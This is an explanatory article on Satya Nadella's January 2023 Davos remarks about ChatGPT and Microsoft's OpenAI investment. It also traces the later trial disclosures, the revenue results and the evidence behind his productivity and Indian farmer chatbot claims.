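# Satya Nadella at Davos in January 2023: ChatGPT, Microsoft and OpenAI

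## Why was everyone at Davos in January 2023 talking about ChatGPT?

In January 2023 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, spoke on stage twice at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, about generative AI, software that produces text, images or code in response to a request. ChatGPT, the best-known example, was then about seven weeks old. It was a chatbot from OpenAI, a San Francisco company in which Microsoft was the main investor. Matt Murray, the editor of the Wall Street Journal, questioned Nadella on 17 January (the Journal interview), and Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder, questioned him on 18 January (the Schwab session). On 23 January, three days after the meeting closed, Microsoft announced its largest investment in OpenAI.

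### The meeting and its mood

The Forum describes itself as an international organisation for public-private cooperation. Its annual meeting is by invitation, and eTrade for all's *Davos 2023* lists who is invited: the heads of partner companies, government leaders, the heads of international bodies, and leading figures from civil society, labour, the media and universities. According to the World Economic Forum's *Cooperation in a Fragmented World* (2023), a press release of 10 January named after the year's theme, more than 2,700 leaders from 130 countries would attend between 16 and 20 January. They would include over 600 chief executives, and more people from business than at any previous meeting. The release devotes a paragraph to the Forum's own metaverse, a shared virtual space for meetings, but doesn't mention ChatGPT.

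Many of the guests expected a bad year. Almost two-thirds of the chief economists surveyed by the World Economic Forum thought a global recession was likely (World Economic Forum, *Chief Economists Say Global Recession Likely In 2023*, 2023). More than half expected high inflation in Europe, and 78% expected multinational firms to lay off workers. In the accounting firm PwC's autumn 2022 poll of 4,410 chief executives, 73% thought global growth would decline over the next twelve months (PwC, 2023). Technology companies were already laying off staff. Microsoft and Amazon began cutting a combined 28,000 jobs on 18 January (Bass, Day and Soper, *Microsoft and Amazon just began cutting 28,000 jobs combined*, 2023).

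Pessimism about the economy may have helped draw attention to ChatGPT. Alan Murray, a journalist who had met 60 chief executives at Davos, told Fortune (2023) that most of them expected a recession but preferred to talk about the big transformations of the next ten years. That is one man's impression, but ChatGPT suited such conversations well because it could apparently do office work, and anyone with a laptop could try it for free.

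### ChatGPT, OpenAI and Microsoft

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI (2022) explained in its launch post that it had fine-tuned ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, meaning that it took a model that had finished training in early 2022 and trained it further for conversation. Human trainers first wrote sample dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant. They then ranked alternative replies from the chatbot. OpenAI used these rankings to build a second model that scored replies, and adjusted the chatbot towards replies that scored well. OpenAI also warned that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers".

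OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 (*ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, HISTORY.com editors, 2025). The underlying model was most of a year old by then. The conversational format and free access were new, and they brought the technology to people who had never used a language model.

Microsoft had backed OpenAI since 2019, when it invested $1 billion, according to Mathews and Kahn in *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say* (2023). That year OpenAI, which had started as a nonprofit, became a capped-profit company, which limited investors' returns and left the nonprofit in control. Microsoft invested again in 2021, according to OpenAI (2023). OpenAI trained its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft already used OpenAI technology in GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. OpenAI's business was still tiny,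 with 2022 revenue of about $35 million, according to sources.

On 10 January, Mathews and Kahn reported that Microsoft planned to invest up to $10 billion more in OpenAI, a figure that the news site Semafor had published first. On 16 January, according to Mackie's *Microsoft Launches Azure OpenAI* (2023), Nadella wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT would soon come to the Azure OpenAI Service, the cloud product through which other businesses pay to use OpenAI's models. Microsoft opened the service to more customers at the same time, although its announcement, *General availability of Azure OpenAI Service expands access* (2023), is dated 17 January.

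The Journal interviewed Nadella on 17 January and published Schechner's report, *Microsoft Plans to Build OpenAI, ChatGPT Features Into All Products* (2023), the same day. On 18 January Nadella announced 10,000 job cuts in a memo to employees, *Focusing on our short- and long-term opportunity* (2023), and also spoke with Schwab. On 23 January Microsoft (2023) announced a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment" in OpenAI without naming a sum. Both conversations therefore took place after the press had reported a $10 billion deal but before either company had confirmed it.

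### What people said about it

By the second day of the meeting, Reuters was describing business leaders who "can't stop talking about a chatbot from San Francisco", in a report carried by the Deccan Herald. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which protects websites from cyberattacks, thought generative AI could already do a junior programmer's work or serve as a "really good thought partner". He said Cloudflare was using it to write code and was looking at whether it could answer questions from non-paying customers faster. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, whose software helps governments follow the movements of armies, told Reuters that an autonomous system that could generate results was "basically obviously useful for war", and that the country that advanced fastest in AI would "define the law of the land". Delegates also talked about ChatBCG, a bot that made presentation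 slides and was named after a management consultancy. According to its website, demand had grown too heavy for it to keep running.

Much of the other talk was about executives' own experiments with ChatGPT. Jeff Maggioncalda of the online-learning company Coursera used it to write emails and speeches, as Horowitz reported in *ChatGPT isn't coming. It's here* for CNN. Christian Lanng of Tradeshift, a supply-chain software firm, also had it write his emails and claimed that nobody had noticed. He had also given it some accounting work that his company paid an expensive outside firm to do. Becky Frankiewicz of the staffing company ManpowerGroup tried it on job descriptions, according to Business Insider's *'Transformative, fascinating': Here's what top executives at Davos are saying about ChatGPT* (2023). In the same article, Rima Qureshi, Verizon's chief strategy officer, was less enthusiastic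 and expected a "hype cycle" before the real applications gradually appeared. Gautam Adani, then Asia's richest man, came home hooked on ChatGPT, according to Business Standard's *Davos 2023* (2023).

Axios' *ChatGPT is the talk of Davos* (2023) reports that AI had displaced crypto and blockchain as the technology of the week. Hanzade Dogan, who chairs the Turkish online retailer Hepsiburada, foresaw cheap legal help and health care, and the investor Jim Breyer predicted that precision medicine would be AI's largest commercial application. The uses that executives could describe from their own work were much more modest, mostly drafting and some coding, and they gave no measurements. Several of the enthusiasts also had a commercial interest because they sold software.

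On 18 January, Schwab asked his audience who already had personal experience with "GPT", and remarked on the response: "It shows the sophistication of the audience." His remark suggests that many people raised their hands, though nobody recorded a count.

Nadella told Schwab he was surprised to be talking about AI so much: "Even I had not expected if you had asked me last month". The technology itself is unlikely to have surprised him, since at the previous Davos meeting, in May 2022, he had told Schwab that "having a copilot for every cognitive task is right within our grasp" (World Economic Forum, 2022). A copilot in this sense is an AI assistant inside another product, and he said GitHub's was already producing 30% of its users' code. His case for AI had changed little in eight months, but more people were ready to listen to it. Nadella's own explanation was similar. He said ChatGPT had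 "captured people's imagination", while Microsoft's work with OpenAI on a supercomputer for large models went back two and a half years.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first attended Davos in January 2024, when he drew "rock star crowds", according to Cheddar. In 2023, therefore, the most prominent advocate for OpenAI's technology at the meeting was Satya Nadella, whose company, Microsoft, had funded much of it and was about to invest more. Some listeners confused the two companies. Sudhaman (2023), who covered the Journal interview for a public-relations trade publication, called ChatGPT Microsoft's own bot.

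### Did Nadella announce a "golden age"?

The best-known line from the visit, that a golden age of AI had arrived and was good for humanity, comes from a World Economic Forum press release, *Satya Nadella Says AI Golden Age Is Here* (2023), published on the day of the Schwab session. The release reports, without quotation marks, that Nadella told Schwab a golden age was under way. It puts "It's Good for Humanity" in quotation marks in the headline, but the words do not appear in the text.

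Neither phrase appears in the transcript that the World Economic Forum published with the session's audio. Nadella came closest when he placed AI "at the beginning of a new S-curve", meaning the path of a technology that starts slowly, spreads fast and then levels off, and predicted that it would be "revolutionary". When Schwab brought up the fear that AI dehumanises people, Nadella replied that Microsoft thought a lot about how "to empower human beings to do more". A press officer could have condensed those answers into the headline.

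Speech-recognition software made the transcript, and the Forum warns that it may contain errors. One is probably in Nadella's story about an Indian farmer who used a bot to get help with a government programme. In the transcript, Nadella says the developer built the bot on "ChatGPT", but the caption to the Forum's video of the same passage, *Satya Nadella on How ChatGPT is Helping Villagers in India*, has "GPT". The caption is more likely to be right, because in mid-January Microsoft was still telling its cloud customers that they would get ChatGPT "soon".

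Software that confuses two similar names is still unlikely to have dropped both of the phrases in the headline. The Forum's edited version of the conversation, by Tobin in *Davos 23*, also lacks both phrases. Tobin probably worked from a separate transcription, because the mistakes in this version are different. It has 7,080 companies where Schwab said "70, 80", and "clouds" where Nadella was addressing Klaus. This version is weaker evidence than the transcript, because Tobin shortened the conversation and cut, among other things, the show of hands and Nadella's remark about the previous month.

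The press release is the weaker document on other points as well:

| Subject | Press release | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer's use of GitHub Copilot | Productivity rose by 80% | The tool generates 80% of his code |
| Microsoft's target for becoming carbon-negative | 2050, in a quotation from Nadella | 2030, in a question from Schwab |
| Quantum computing | Microsoft "will achieve quantum supremacy" | A general-purpose machine is "still a ways away" |

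The first difference matters most for what follows, since a tool can write four-fifths of a programmer's code without making the programmer 80% more productive. Mishearing does not easily explain the differences. Some of the release's other quotations tidy up things Nadella did say, but at least one has no close match in the transcript. In it, he sees "these technologies acting as a co-pilot" that lets people do more with less. Nadella used both ideas, but at separate points. Horowitz nonetheless repeated the sentence for CNN as something Nadella had told an audience in Davos. The Indian news agency ANI reused the headline as well, in ThePrint's *Satya Nadella says golden age of Artificial Intelligence is here*.

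Two days later, the World Economic Forum's closing statement, *Speed, Cooperation and Resilience Can Mend a Fragmented World* (2023), repeated the phrase without attributing it to Nadella. It stated that the golden age of AI was under way and that technology would provide more ways to bring people together. The first release had presented the claim about technology as a quotation from Nadella. This suggests that the Forum's press office wrote both texts.

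The World Economic Forum also has a video of the session, *Davos AM23*, which would be better evidence than any of these texts. Nadella could also have used the words elsewhere that week, though the Forum placed the "golden age" remark in his talk with Schwab. For now, it is safest to treat "golden age" as the Forum's summary of an optimistic speaker, and "good for humanity" should not be printed as a quotation from him.

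The Journal interview has a thinner written record. The Wall Street Journal published the conversation as a podcast, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella's Big Bet on AI*, but most quotations in circulation come from reporters who chose what to write down. One of these can be roughly checked against the transcript of the Schwab session a day later. In Sudhaman's report, Nadella ends a story about rural India on 17 January by calling it "diffusion of technology that I've never seen". In the Schwab transcript, he ends the same story with "I've never seen that type of diffusion."

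## How did Microsoft plan to make money from OpenAI's models?

In the Journal interview, Nadella described three ways for Microsoft to make money from its early investment in OpenAI, Sinclair reported in *Microsoft plans to add AI capabilities into every product* for the trade site GamesIndustry.biz. Microsoft would sell access to OpenAI's tools through Azure and offer the underlying models as a platform on which any organisation in any industry could build. It would also add the technology to its own software: "Every product of Microsoft will have some of the same AI capabilities". Schechner's headline in the Journal highlighted the plan for Microsoft's own products, although Nadella gave no specific examples.

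### Three ways to sell a model

Selling access and offering a platform overlapped, because both ran through the Azure OpenAI Service, where customers paid for what they used. They differed in whether the customer used a model for its own work or to build a product for other people. Microsoft earned more when such a product gained users. The Indian chatbot that Nadella described to Schwab was a product built for other people.

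Microsoft had introduced the service in November 2021. In the week of Davos it offered GPT-3.5 for writing text, Codex for writing code and DALL-E 2 for making pictures from descriptions. ChatGPT was to follow "soon". The accounting firm KPMG was using the service to sort out companies' tax payments when the records were incomplete. Moveworks, a startup that sells support software to IT and HR departments, used it to find gaps in its customers' internal help pages and draft articles to fill them. Al Jazeera endorsed the service mostly for what it might do for its journalists, such as summarising and translating. None of the three quantified the benefit.

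Businesses could also buy access directly from OpenAI through its API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Azure's selling point was the security, privacy and reliability that large companies expect from a cloud supplier. OpenAI's API also ran on Azure, so Microsoft stood to earn money from the computing even when OpenAI made the sale.

Microsoft had already begun adding AI to its own products. The same service powered GitHub Copilot, a new design tool called Microsoft Designer, and a feature that wrote formulas from plain English in the data-analysis program Power BI. A software company can charge separately for such features or use them to justify a higher price for the whole product. Microsoft had hundreds of millions of office workers as customers, so even a small extra charge could bring in a lot of money if enough paid it.

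### The platform argument

In the Schwab session, Nadella gave a broader reason to expect demand. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said the last major platforms, mobile and cloud, had arrived around 2007 and 2008 and taken 15 years to go mainstream. He thought this generation of AI was showing the same kind of "platform shift". The owner of a platform can collect money from everyone who builds on it, without guessing which of their products will succeed. Nadella also predicted that spending on technology would rise as a share of GDP once the slowdown ended.

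He based this partly on engineering. He said progress from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and "what's coming" was non-linear, and that the models were showing "emergent capability", which usually means abilities that appear as models grow, without direct training for them. Training large models required "a complete rethink" of how a computing system is designed, he said, so Microsoft had built a supercomputer in Azure for the work with OpenAI. Microsoft had announced the first of several such machines in 2020 and described it as a top-five supercomputer. Few companies could afford to build such machines, which makes this a stronger commercial argument than the comparison with phones. That comparison is also imperfect because Microsoft owned the cloud but another company made the models.

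The terms the two companies published on 23 January only partly addressed that gap. Azure would be the exclusive cloud provider for OpenAI's research, products and API. This was not a new concession, since OpenAI wrote that Azure would "remain" exclusive. Each company could also "independently commercialize" the resulting technology, so OpenAI was free to sell ChatGPT to the same businesses Microsoft was trying to win. If it did, Microsoft would still be paid for the computing, but OpenAI would have the customer.

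Neither statement disclosed what return Microsoft would get on its investment. OpenAI wrote only that it was still a capped-profit company, and the size of the cap on Microsoft's returns became public in court more than three years later.

### What the trial disclosed

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in 2024. He alleged that they had abandoned the nonprofit mission he had helped fund, and that Microsoft had helped them do it. The case, Musk v. Altman, went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and Nadella testified on 11 May. According to Quartz, the evidence showed that Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. This confirmed the $10 billion figure that Mathews and Kahn had reported a week before Davos.

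Musk's lawyers also produced an email from April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. GeekWire reported that Nadella wrote in it that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had launched its personal computer in 1981 with an operating system from Microsoft, then a small supplier, and Microsoft ended up with the better business. Nadella argued publicly that a platform shift was coming, and the email suggests he worried that OpenAI would own the new platform.

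On the stand, Nadella called the investment a "one-way door". Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so its own researchers had less computing power. He said Microsoft was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development", and he had wanted to be sure it could use the results.

According to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026), the 2023 agreement widened Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology to include artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human cognitive abilities. It also gave Microsoft exclusive rights to commercialise OpenAI's intellectual property. Presumably this excluded only third companies, since OpenAI kept the right to sell its own work. Microsoft could also place 20 engineers inside OpenAI over the first three years, and Nadella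 agreed that this would make one in ten engineers there a Microsoft employee. The statements of 23 January mentioned neither AGI rights nor embedded engineers.

### Was the $92 billion a forecast or a ceiling?

In January 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent the board a memo about the investment, which gave Microsoft a target redemption amount of $92 billion. This was the sum an investor was entitled to receive before its claim was satisfied, and it was about seven times Microsoft's cumulative investment of $13 billion. From 2025 the amount would also grow by 20% a year until OpenAI had paid it. Four such increases would have taken it to about $191 billion. Luciano-Adams also mentions adjustments for inflation, which would have raised it further.

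The $92 billion figure is better described as a cap on Microsoft's return, though one that rose over time. GeekWire wrote that the memo was "projecting" the return and The Next Web called it a "return projection", which both suggest a forecast, while Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) treats it as a goal. But OpenAI's investors had capped returns, and any profit left after they had all received their target amounts was to go to the nonprofit. The fixed 20% yearly increase also fits a contract that rewards an investor for waiting better than it fits a forecast. GeekWire also reported that the 2025 restructuring removed "the caps" on Microsoft's returns. The board may well have hoped to reach the cap, but the accounts of the memo give no estimate of how likely that was.

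The cap also covered only Microsoft's return as an investor. It would not have limited what Microsoft earned from selling Copilot or Azure to its own customers.

The memo's main figures are secure because Nadella confirmed them on the stand, and both Bloomberg Law and GeekWire reported the $92 billion. The figures for other investors are less certain because they come from Luciano-Adams' account of testimony by David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who appeared for Musk. Schizer said that OpenAI would have to make $275 billion for everyone to receive their target amount. Microsoft's share of that was about a third, while the nonprofit's was $6.08 billion, or about 2.2%, for intellectual property valued at $60.8 million. Schizer asked, "Is Microsoft's contribution really [15 times] more important?"

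That comparison omits that the nonprofit's target was 100 times the value of its contribution, against seven times for Microsoft, and that the nonprofit was due to receive everything after the $275 billion. The low valuation of its contribution may be exactly what Schizer objected to, though. His stronger point was about the 20% increases, which would have delayed the nonprofit's right to everything that remained. If every other investor's claim had grown at that rate for four years, and OpenAI had paid nothing in the meantime, the nonprofit would have had to wait until profits passed $550 billion.

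### Charity or risky bet?

The 2023 investment convinced Musk that OpenAI was abandoning its mission. "I was concerned they were really trying to steal the charity," he testified. His lawyers could point to how little the nonprofit had done. Under cross-examination, Nadella said he knew of no full-time employees there before March 2026, and of no grants, research or open-source technology that it had produced.

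Nadella answered that Microsoft had taken a risk when nobody else would. When Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, remarked that $92 billion was "not bad", Nadella told him to write "zero" or "negative" next to it. He said that Microsoft had also spent a good deal on computing beyond the $13 billion, and that the partnership had produced one of the largest nonprofits in the world. By then the nonprofit held 26% of OpenAI's business, a stake OpenAI's representatives valued at close to $200 billion.

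Microsoft took a real risk, especially in April 2022, when OpenAI had almost no revenue and no chatbot. But with a possible return of seven times its investment, Microsoft needed only about a one-in-seven chance of full payment to break even on average, leaving aside the cost of waiting and the extra spending on computing. The terms could still have been bad for the nonprofit, and Nadella's answer does not settle whether its board should have agreed to them.

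*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that on 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline to sue. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the advisory verdict and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested that an appeal might be difficult because the timing of the lawsuit was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

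### What became of the partnership

By the time of the trial, the two companies had replaced most of the 2023 terms. OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025 that its business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27%, valued at about $135 billion, in place of its capped claim. The companies changed the agreement again in 2026.

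| Term | January 2023 | October 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's return as an investor | Up to $92 billion, growing 20% a year from 2025 | Stake of about 27%, with no cap | Stake of about 27% |
| Rights to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive | Exclusive until AGI; rights to models and products last until 2032 | Non-exclusive |
| Cloud | Azure only | API on Azure only; other products on any cloud | Any cloud for all products |
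| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Not in the public announcement | Continues until an expert panel verifies AGI | Capped, reportedly at $38 billion |

Microsoft gained from the exchange on paper. Its $135 billion stake was worth about ten times its investment and well above the $92 billion, which could have grown to only about $110 billion after one increase. The stake has probably gained value, because the nonprofit's slightly smaller one was worth nearly $200 billion by May 2026. But it can also lose value, unlike a fixed claim. Nadella testified that Microsoft could have expected a larger share if OpenAI had become an ordinary company.

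Microsoft later gave up exclusive control over where OpenAI's technology is sold, which had been part of the plan from Davos. In 2025 it lost the right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, although OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The 2026 amendment then let other clouds offer all of OpenAI's products, so customers no longer have to buy them through Azure or from OpenAI itself.

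### Did the three routes make money?

Microsoft (2026) told investors that its AI business had reached an annual revenue run rate of more than $37 billion by April 2026, up 123% in a year. A run rate is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year. Azure as a whole took in $33.17 billion between July and September, according to *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026). Azure grew 48%, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results. It is hard to say how much of that growth comes from AI, because Microsoft had stopped publishing AI's contribution by October 2025 (Directions on Microsoft, 2025).

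Microsoft (2026) reported that Foundry, the Azure service through which customers now reach OpenAI's models, had 100,000 customers by July 2026 and offered over 11,000 models, including those of Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. Microsoft was also making more models of its own. Nadella told investors that in its new system "every model is substitutable", and said he wanted customers not to "outsource their core IP". Two months earlier he had told a jury that Microsoft had more or less done that with OpenAI. Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026) described a move from an early lead built on OpenAI to a mix of in-house and outside models.

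AI in "every product" has been slower to make money. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel and Microsoft's other office software, had over 20 million paid seats (individual licences) in April 2026 and over 30 million in July. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results* (2026) estimated that Microsoft 365 had about 464 million paid seats in all, which would mean that about one in fifteen had paid Copilot licences three and a half years after Davos. Microsoft gave no new total in October, but Nadella said that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter (Millward, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, 2026). Microsoft has also begun to charge by use for some Copilot work, so the number of seats may become a poorer guide to what it earns from Copilot.

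OpenAI became one of Microsoft's biggest sources of AI revenue. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including its share of OpenAI's revenue, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). At the trial, a Microsoft executive had said the relationship had brought in only about $9.5 billion in total. His testimony was recorded, so it may have covered an earlier period, or he may have counted less of the revenue. Between July and September 2026, Microsoft made $10 billion from OpenAI, which was about 11% of its revenue and more than it made from Xbox, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026).

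*"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) describes an analysis suggesting that around 70% of Microsoft's AI business depends on OpenAI. The 70% is plausible as a rough estimate, since $24.1 billion is about 65% of the April run rate, though the two figures cover different periods and may not count the same things. Microsoft's order book shows a similar dependence. Commercial revenue under contract but not yet earned grew 84% in the year to June 2026, and 25% without OpenAI.

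Microsoft does not publish its profit on these revenues, which also have to pay for a great deal of equipment. Its capital spending was $45.2 billion between July and September 2026 alone, though not all of it was for AI. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI added nearly $5 billion in gains during the year to June, according to Fortune (2026).

In October 2026 Nadella said that a cloud company relying on "like four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you" is "not a business, as far as I'm concerned". Nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June came from customers other than the leading AI developers, but its AI revenue alone comes much closer to depending on a few customers.

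## What did Nadella promise about productivity and jobs, and has it held up?

At Davos, Nadella promised that AI would raise productivity across the economy and that low-paid workers would share in the gains. Later evidence supports the productivity promise, at least for programmers, better than the wage promise.

### Surplus first

Nadella told Schwab that inflation-adjusted growth around the world had been "pretty weak" and that AI could help boost it, according to the World Economic Forum transcript. In the Journal interview a day earlier, he had said that the economy needed something that "truly changes the productivity curve", as Sudhaman reported. He argued that higher productivity would bring real growth. "Let's create that economic surplus and then talk about how to distribute it," he said.

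This order makes some sense, since a country can't share out gains it doesn't have. But by the time the discussion starts, the surplus will have owners, who may not want to give it up. People who lose their jobs early also need help before the gains arrive. Nadella told Schwab that growth had to be "equitable" and that this had to be considered "at the core". He was talking about spreading growth across regions, industries and small businesses, which is compatible with leaving the division between workers and owners until later.

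Nadella granted that fears that knowledge workers would be displaced were real. He said countries understood better than in the first phase of globalisation that social cohesion depends on jobs. He expected experts in the previous era's AI to have the hardest time adapting. He advised people to "not bet against this technology", and in Sinclair's fuller version of the quotation he added that they should have it help them in their jobs.

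Nadella also expected AI to raise wages in low-income jobs. He gave Schwab the example of a front-line worker who knows the business but has no IT skills. That worker could describe a routine task in ordinary language, have software automate it, and so do work that used to need an IT specialist. Three weeks later, at the launch of Microsoft's AI-powered Bing search engine, he told CNBC's Jon Fortt that these workers' pay goes up "because they're now considered part of I.T."

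That last step is weak because, although an employer may pay more for the new skill, many other people can offer it too if AI makes it easy to acquire. In *Microsoft's Satya Nadella on Why the AI Push is His Most Important Work*, Fortt raised a different objection, that the workers who benefit are often not the ones who were displaced. He then moved on to layoffs, so Nadella never answered it. Nadella had already called displacement "harsh, hard" and said that society would have to provide retraining and wage support. He also warned against the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work.

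### Karpathy's 80%

Nadella's first example of higher productivity was Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had led the computer-vision team for Tesla's Autopilot. In December 2022 Karpathy posted on Twitter that GitHub Copilot had "dramatically accelerated" his coding. SiliconANGLE's *As generative AI accelerates coding for developers* (2023) quotes him as saying that it "already writes ~80% of my code, ~80% accuracy". He added that he now mostly wrote prompts and edited the results.

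Nadella correctly told Schwab that Copilot was generating 80% of Karpathy's code, but his claim that this gave Karpathy "80% leverage" was vague. He also left out the figure for the code's accuracy. The World Economic Forum press release reported the leverage claim as an 80% rise in productivity, which Karpathy had never claimed.

A share of code and a gain in output are different quantities, because programmers do other work and somebody has to check what the AI writes. Thomas Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, said that developers write code for only two to four hours a day, in Freethink's *GitHub CEO says Copilot will write 80% of code "sooner than later"*. Take a programmer who works eight hours, three of them writing code, and let AI write 80% of that code. Writing this part by hand would have taken 2.4 hours. The gain depends on how long the programmer now spends prompting, checking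 and correcting instead:

| Time spent on the AI's code | Hours for the same day's work | Change in output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | +43% |
| 1.2 hours | 6.8 | +18% |
| 2.4 hours | 8.0 | 0% |
| 3 hours | 8.6 | −7% |

An 80% gain is impossible in this example because the programmer would have to finish the day's work in under four and a half hours, and the meetings, crash reports and other tasks alone take five. AI that also took over some of those tasks could do better, but Copilot in 2022 mostly suggested code.

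Karpathy's later figures are hard to compare with his first one. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he went from about 80% manual coding in November 2025 to 80% coding by AI agents in December. Three years earlier he had credited Copilot with 80% of his code, so he presumably now counted accepting Copilot's suggestions as manual work. The change to agents was still large, since he had said in October 2025 that agents "just don't work".

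### The farmer and the chatbot

Nadella's second example was an Indian farmer who asked a bot for help with a government programme, refused to visit the website it recommended, and had the bot complete the task for him. He told the story as evidence that AI would reach poor people within months.

Nadella had seen a demonstration. When he retold the story on 7 February 2023, he said India's Ministry of Electronics and IT had built the demo and shown it to him in Mumbai, as quoted in MediaNama's *What is India's translation tech*. The ministry's team was Bhashini, which runs a public platform for translating between Indian languages. Officials told the Indian Express they had shown Nadella a model of a WhatsApp chatbot they were testing, according to Neowin's *Indian government building a ChatGPT-powered WhatsApp bot to help its farmers*. In these accounts, neither Nadella nor the officials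 identified the farmer, who could have been a ministry official playing the part.

The test version also did less than Nadella described. According to MediaNama's summary of the same Indian Express report, it handled only simple queries about government schemes, and officials would not commit to a release date. Users could not yet ask whether they were eligible for a scheme, though that might become possible later. The demo may have included a staged application, but there is no sign that a farmer could get a real one completed.

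A similar chatbot, Jugalbandi, reached villagers in Biwan, in the northern state of Haryana, in April 2023. Microsoft built it with AI4Bharat, a language-technology centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and OpenNyAI, a group that uses AI to widen access to the law. *Making Government Multilingual* names its main parts, which work in this order:

1. The villager sends a WhatsApp message. If it is spoken, a speech-recognition model turns it into text.
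2. A translation model puts the text into English.
3. The system searches a collection of government documents for passages that bear on the question.
4. A GPT model receives the question together with those passages and writes an answer.
5. The translation model puts the answer into the villager's language, and a speech model reads it aloud if the question was spoken.

The third and fourth steps are called retrieval-augmented generation. This is probably what Nadella meant when he said that the developer had "trained" GPT on all of the Indian government's documents. Training changes the model, whereas retrieval gives an unchanged model text to use in its answer, so developers can add a new scheme by adding a document. Pratyush Kumar, who worked on Jugalbandi at AI4Bharat and Microsoft Research India, said that the government could "just upload documents and it works", which describes retrieval.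 There may also have been some training, because Microsoft's *With help from next-generation AI, Indian villagers gain easier access to government services* describes the models as "fine-tuned" on government data.

A model trained on all of the government's documents sounds as if it could tell the farmer about every scheme, but a retrieval system can find only the documents in its collection. In spring 2023, Jugalbandi covered 171 of about 20,000 government programmes, less than 1%. The Bhashini test bot's information ended in 2021, according to MediaNama, so it may have relied mostly on what GPT had learned before anyone in India adapted it.

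Jugalbandi was still useful. Vandna, an 18-year-old student, asked it in Hindi which scholarships she could get, chose one from its list, and learned who was eligible and which documents she needed. But she then had to complete the application herself. In the demo Nadella described, the bot had appeared to let a person complete an application by speaking. Microsoft wrote that people could "theoretically" do this once developers had connected such chatbots to government computers.

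The government went further with Kisan e-Mitra, a chatbot for the farmers' income-support scheme PM-KISAN. It opened in September 2023 in five languages, with support from Bhashini and the EkStep Foundation, according to News On AIR's *Union Minister Kailash Choudhary launches PM KISAN AI-Chatbot (Kisan e-Mitra)* (2023). A year later it had answered more than 8.2 million queries from 5 million farmers, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. Those farmers were about 5% of the scheme's 95 million beneficiaries.

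The later usage figures contradict each other. Apolitical's *Kisan e-Mitra* cites government reporting from April 2025 of over 20,000 queries a day and 9.2 million in total. In September the Press Information Bureau gave the same daily rate and a total of more than 9.5 million, but in December IANS's *AI booster for agriculture* gave a lower total of 9.3 million. In February 2026 a minister's reply published by the Parliament of India gave a total of 9.5 million and a rate of over 8,000 queries a day. Even at that lower rate, the total would have grown by about 2.4 million since April, but the reported total grew by only about 300,000, so either the daily rates are too high or the totals are out of date.

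Millions of farmers have therefore used a chatbot roughly like the one Nadella described, though the figures don't show how many got a correct answer or a payment they would otherwise have missed. As of August 2026, the government had not comprehensively assessed what its AI tools had done for farming, according to IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact* (2026).

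Nadella was still telling the story at Davos in January 2026. NDTV's *At Davos, Satya Nadella Recalls Indian Farmer's AI Adoption* (2026) quotes him describing a rural farmer who "was able to use a bot" to work through farm subsidies in his own language. In the quoted version, he no longer mentioned that it was a demo.

### Ten thousand layoffs

On the day he spoke to Schwab, Nadella announced that Microsoft planned to cut 10,000 jobs, just under 5% of its workforce, by the end of March. He told employees in a memo that the main reasons were that customers were economising after spending heavily on technology during the pandemic, and that organisations everywhere were cautious because of actual or expected recessions. Microsoft would take a $1.2 billion charge for severance, changes to its hardware range and giving up office space.

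In the memo, Nadella described AI as the "next major wave of computing" and wrote that Microsoft would keep hiring in strategic areas and move capital and staff towards long-term growth. He did not write that AI could do the work of the people who were leaving. Five days later, Microsoft announced the OpenAI investment. People can lose their jobs because a company is spending on AI, well before AI can do those jobs, and the memo is better evidence of this than of automation.

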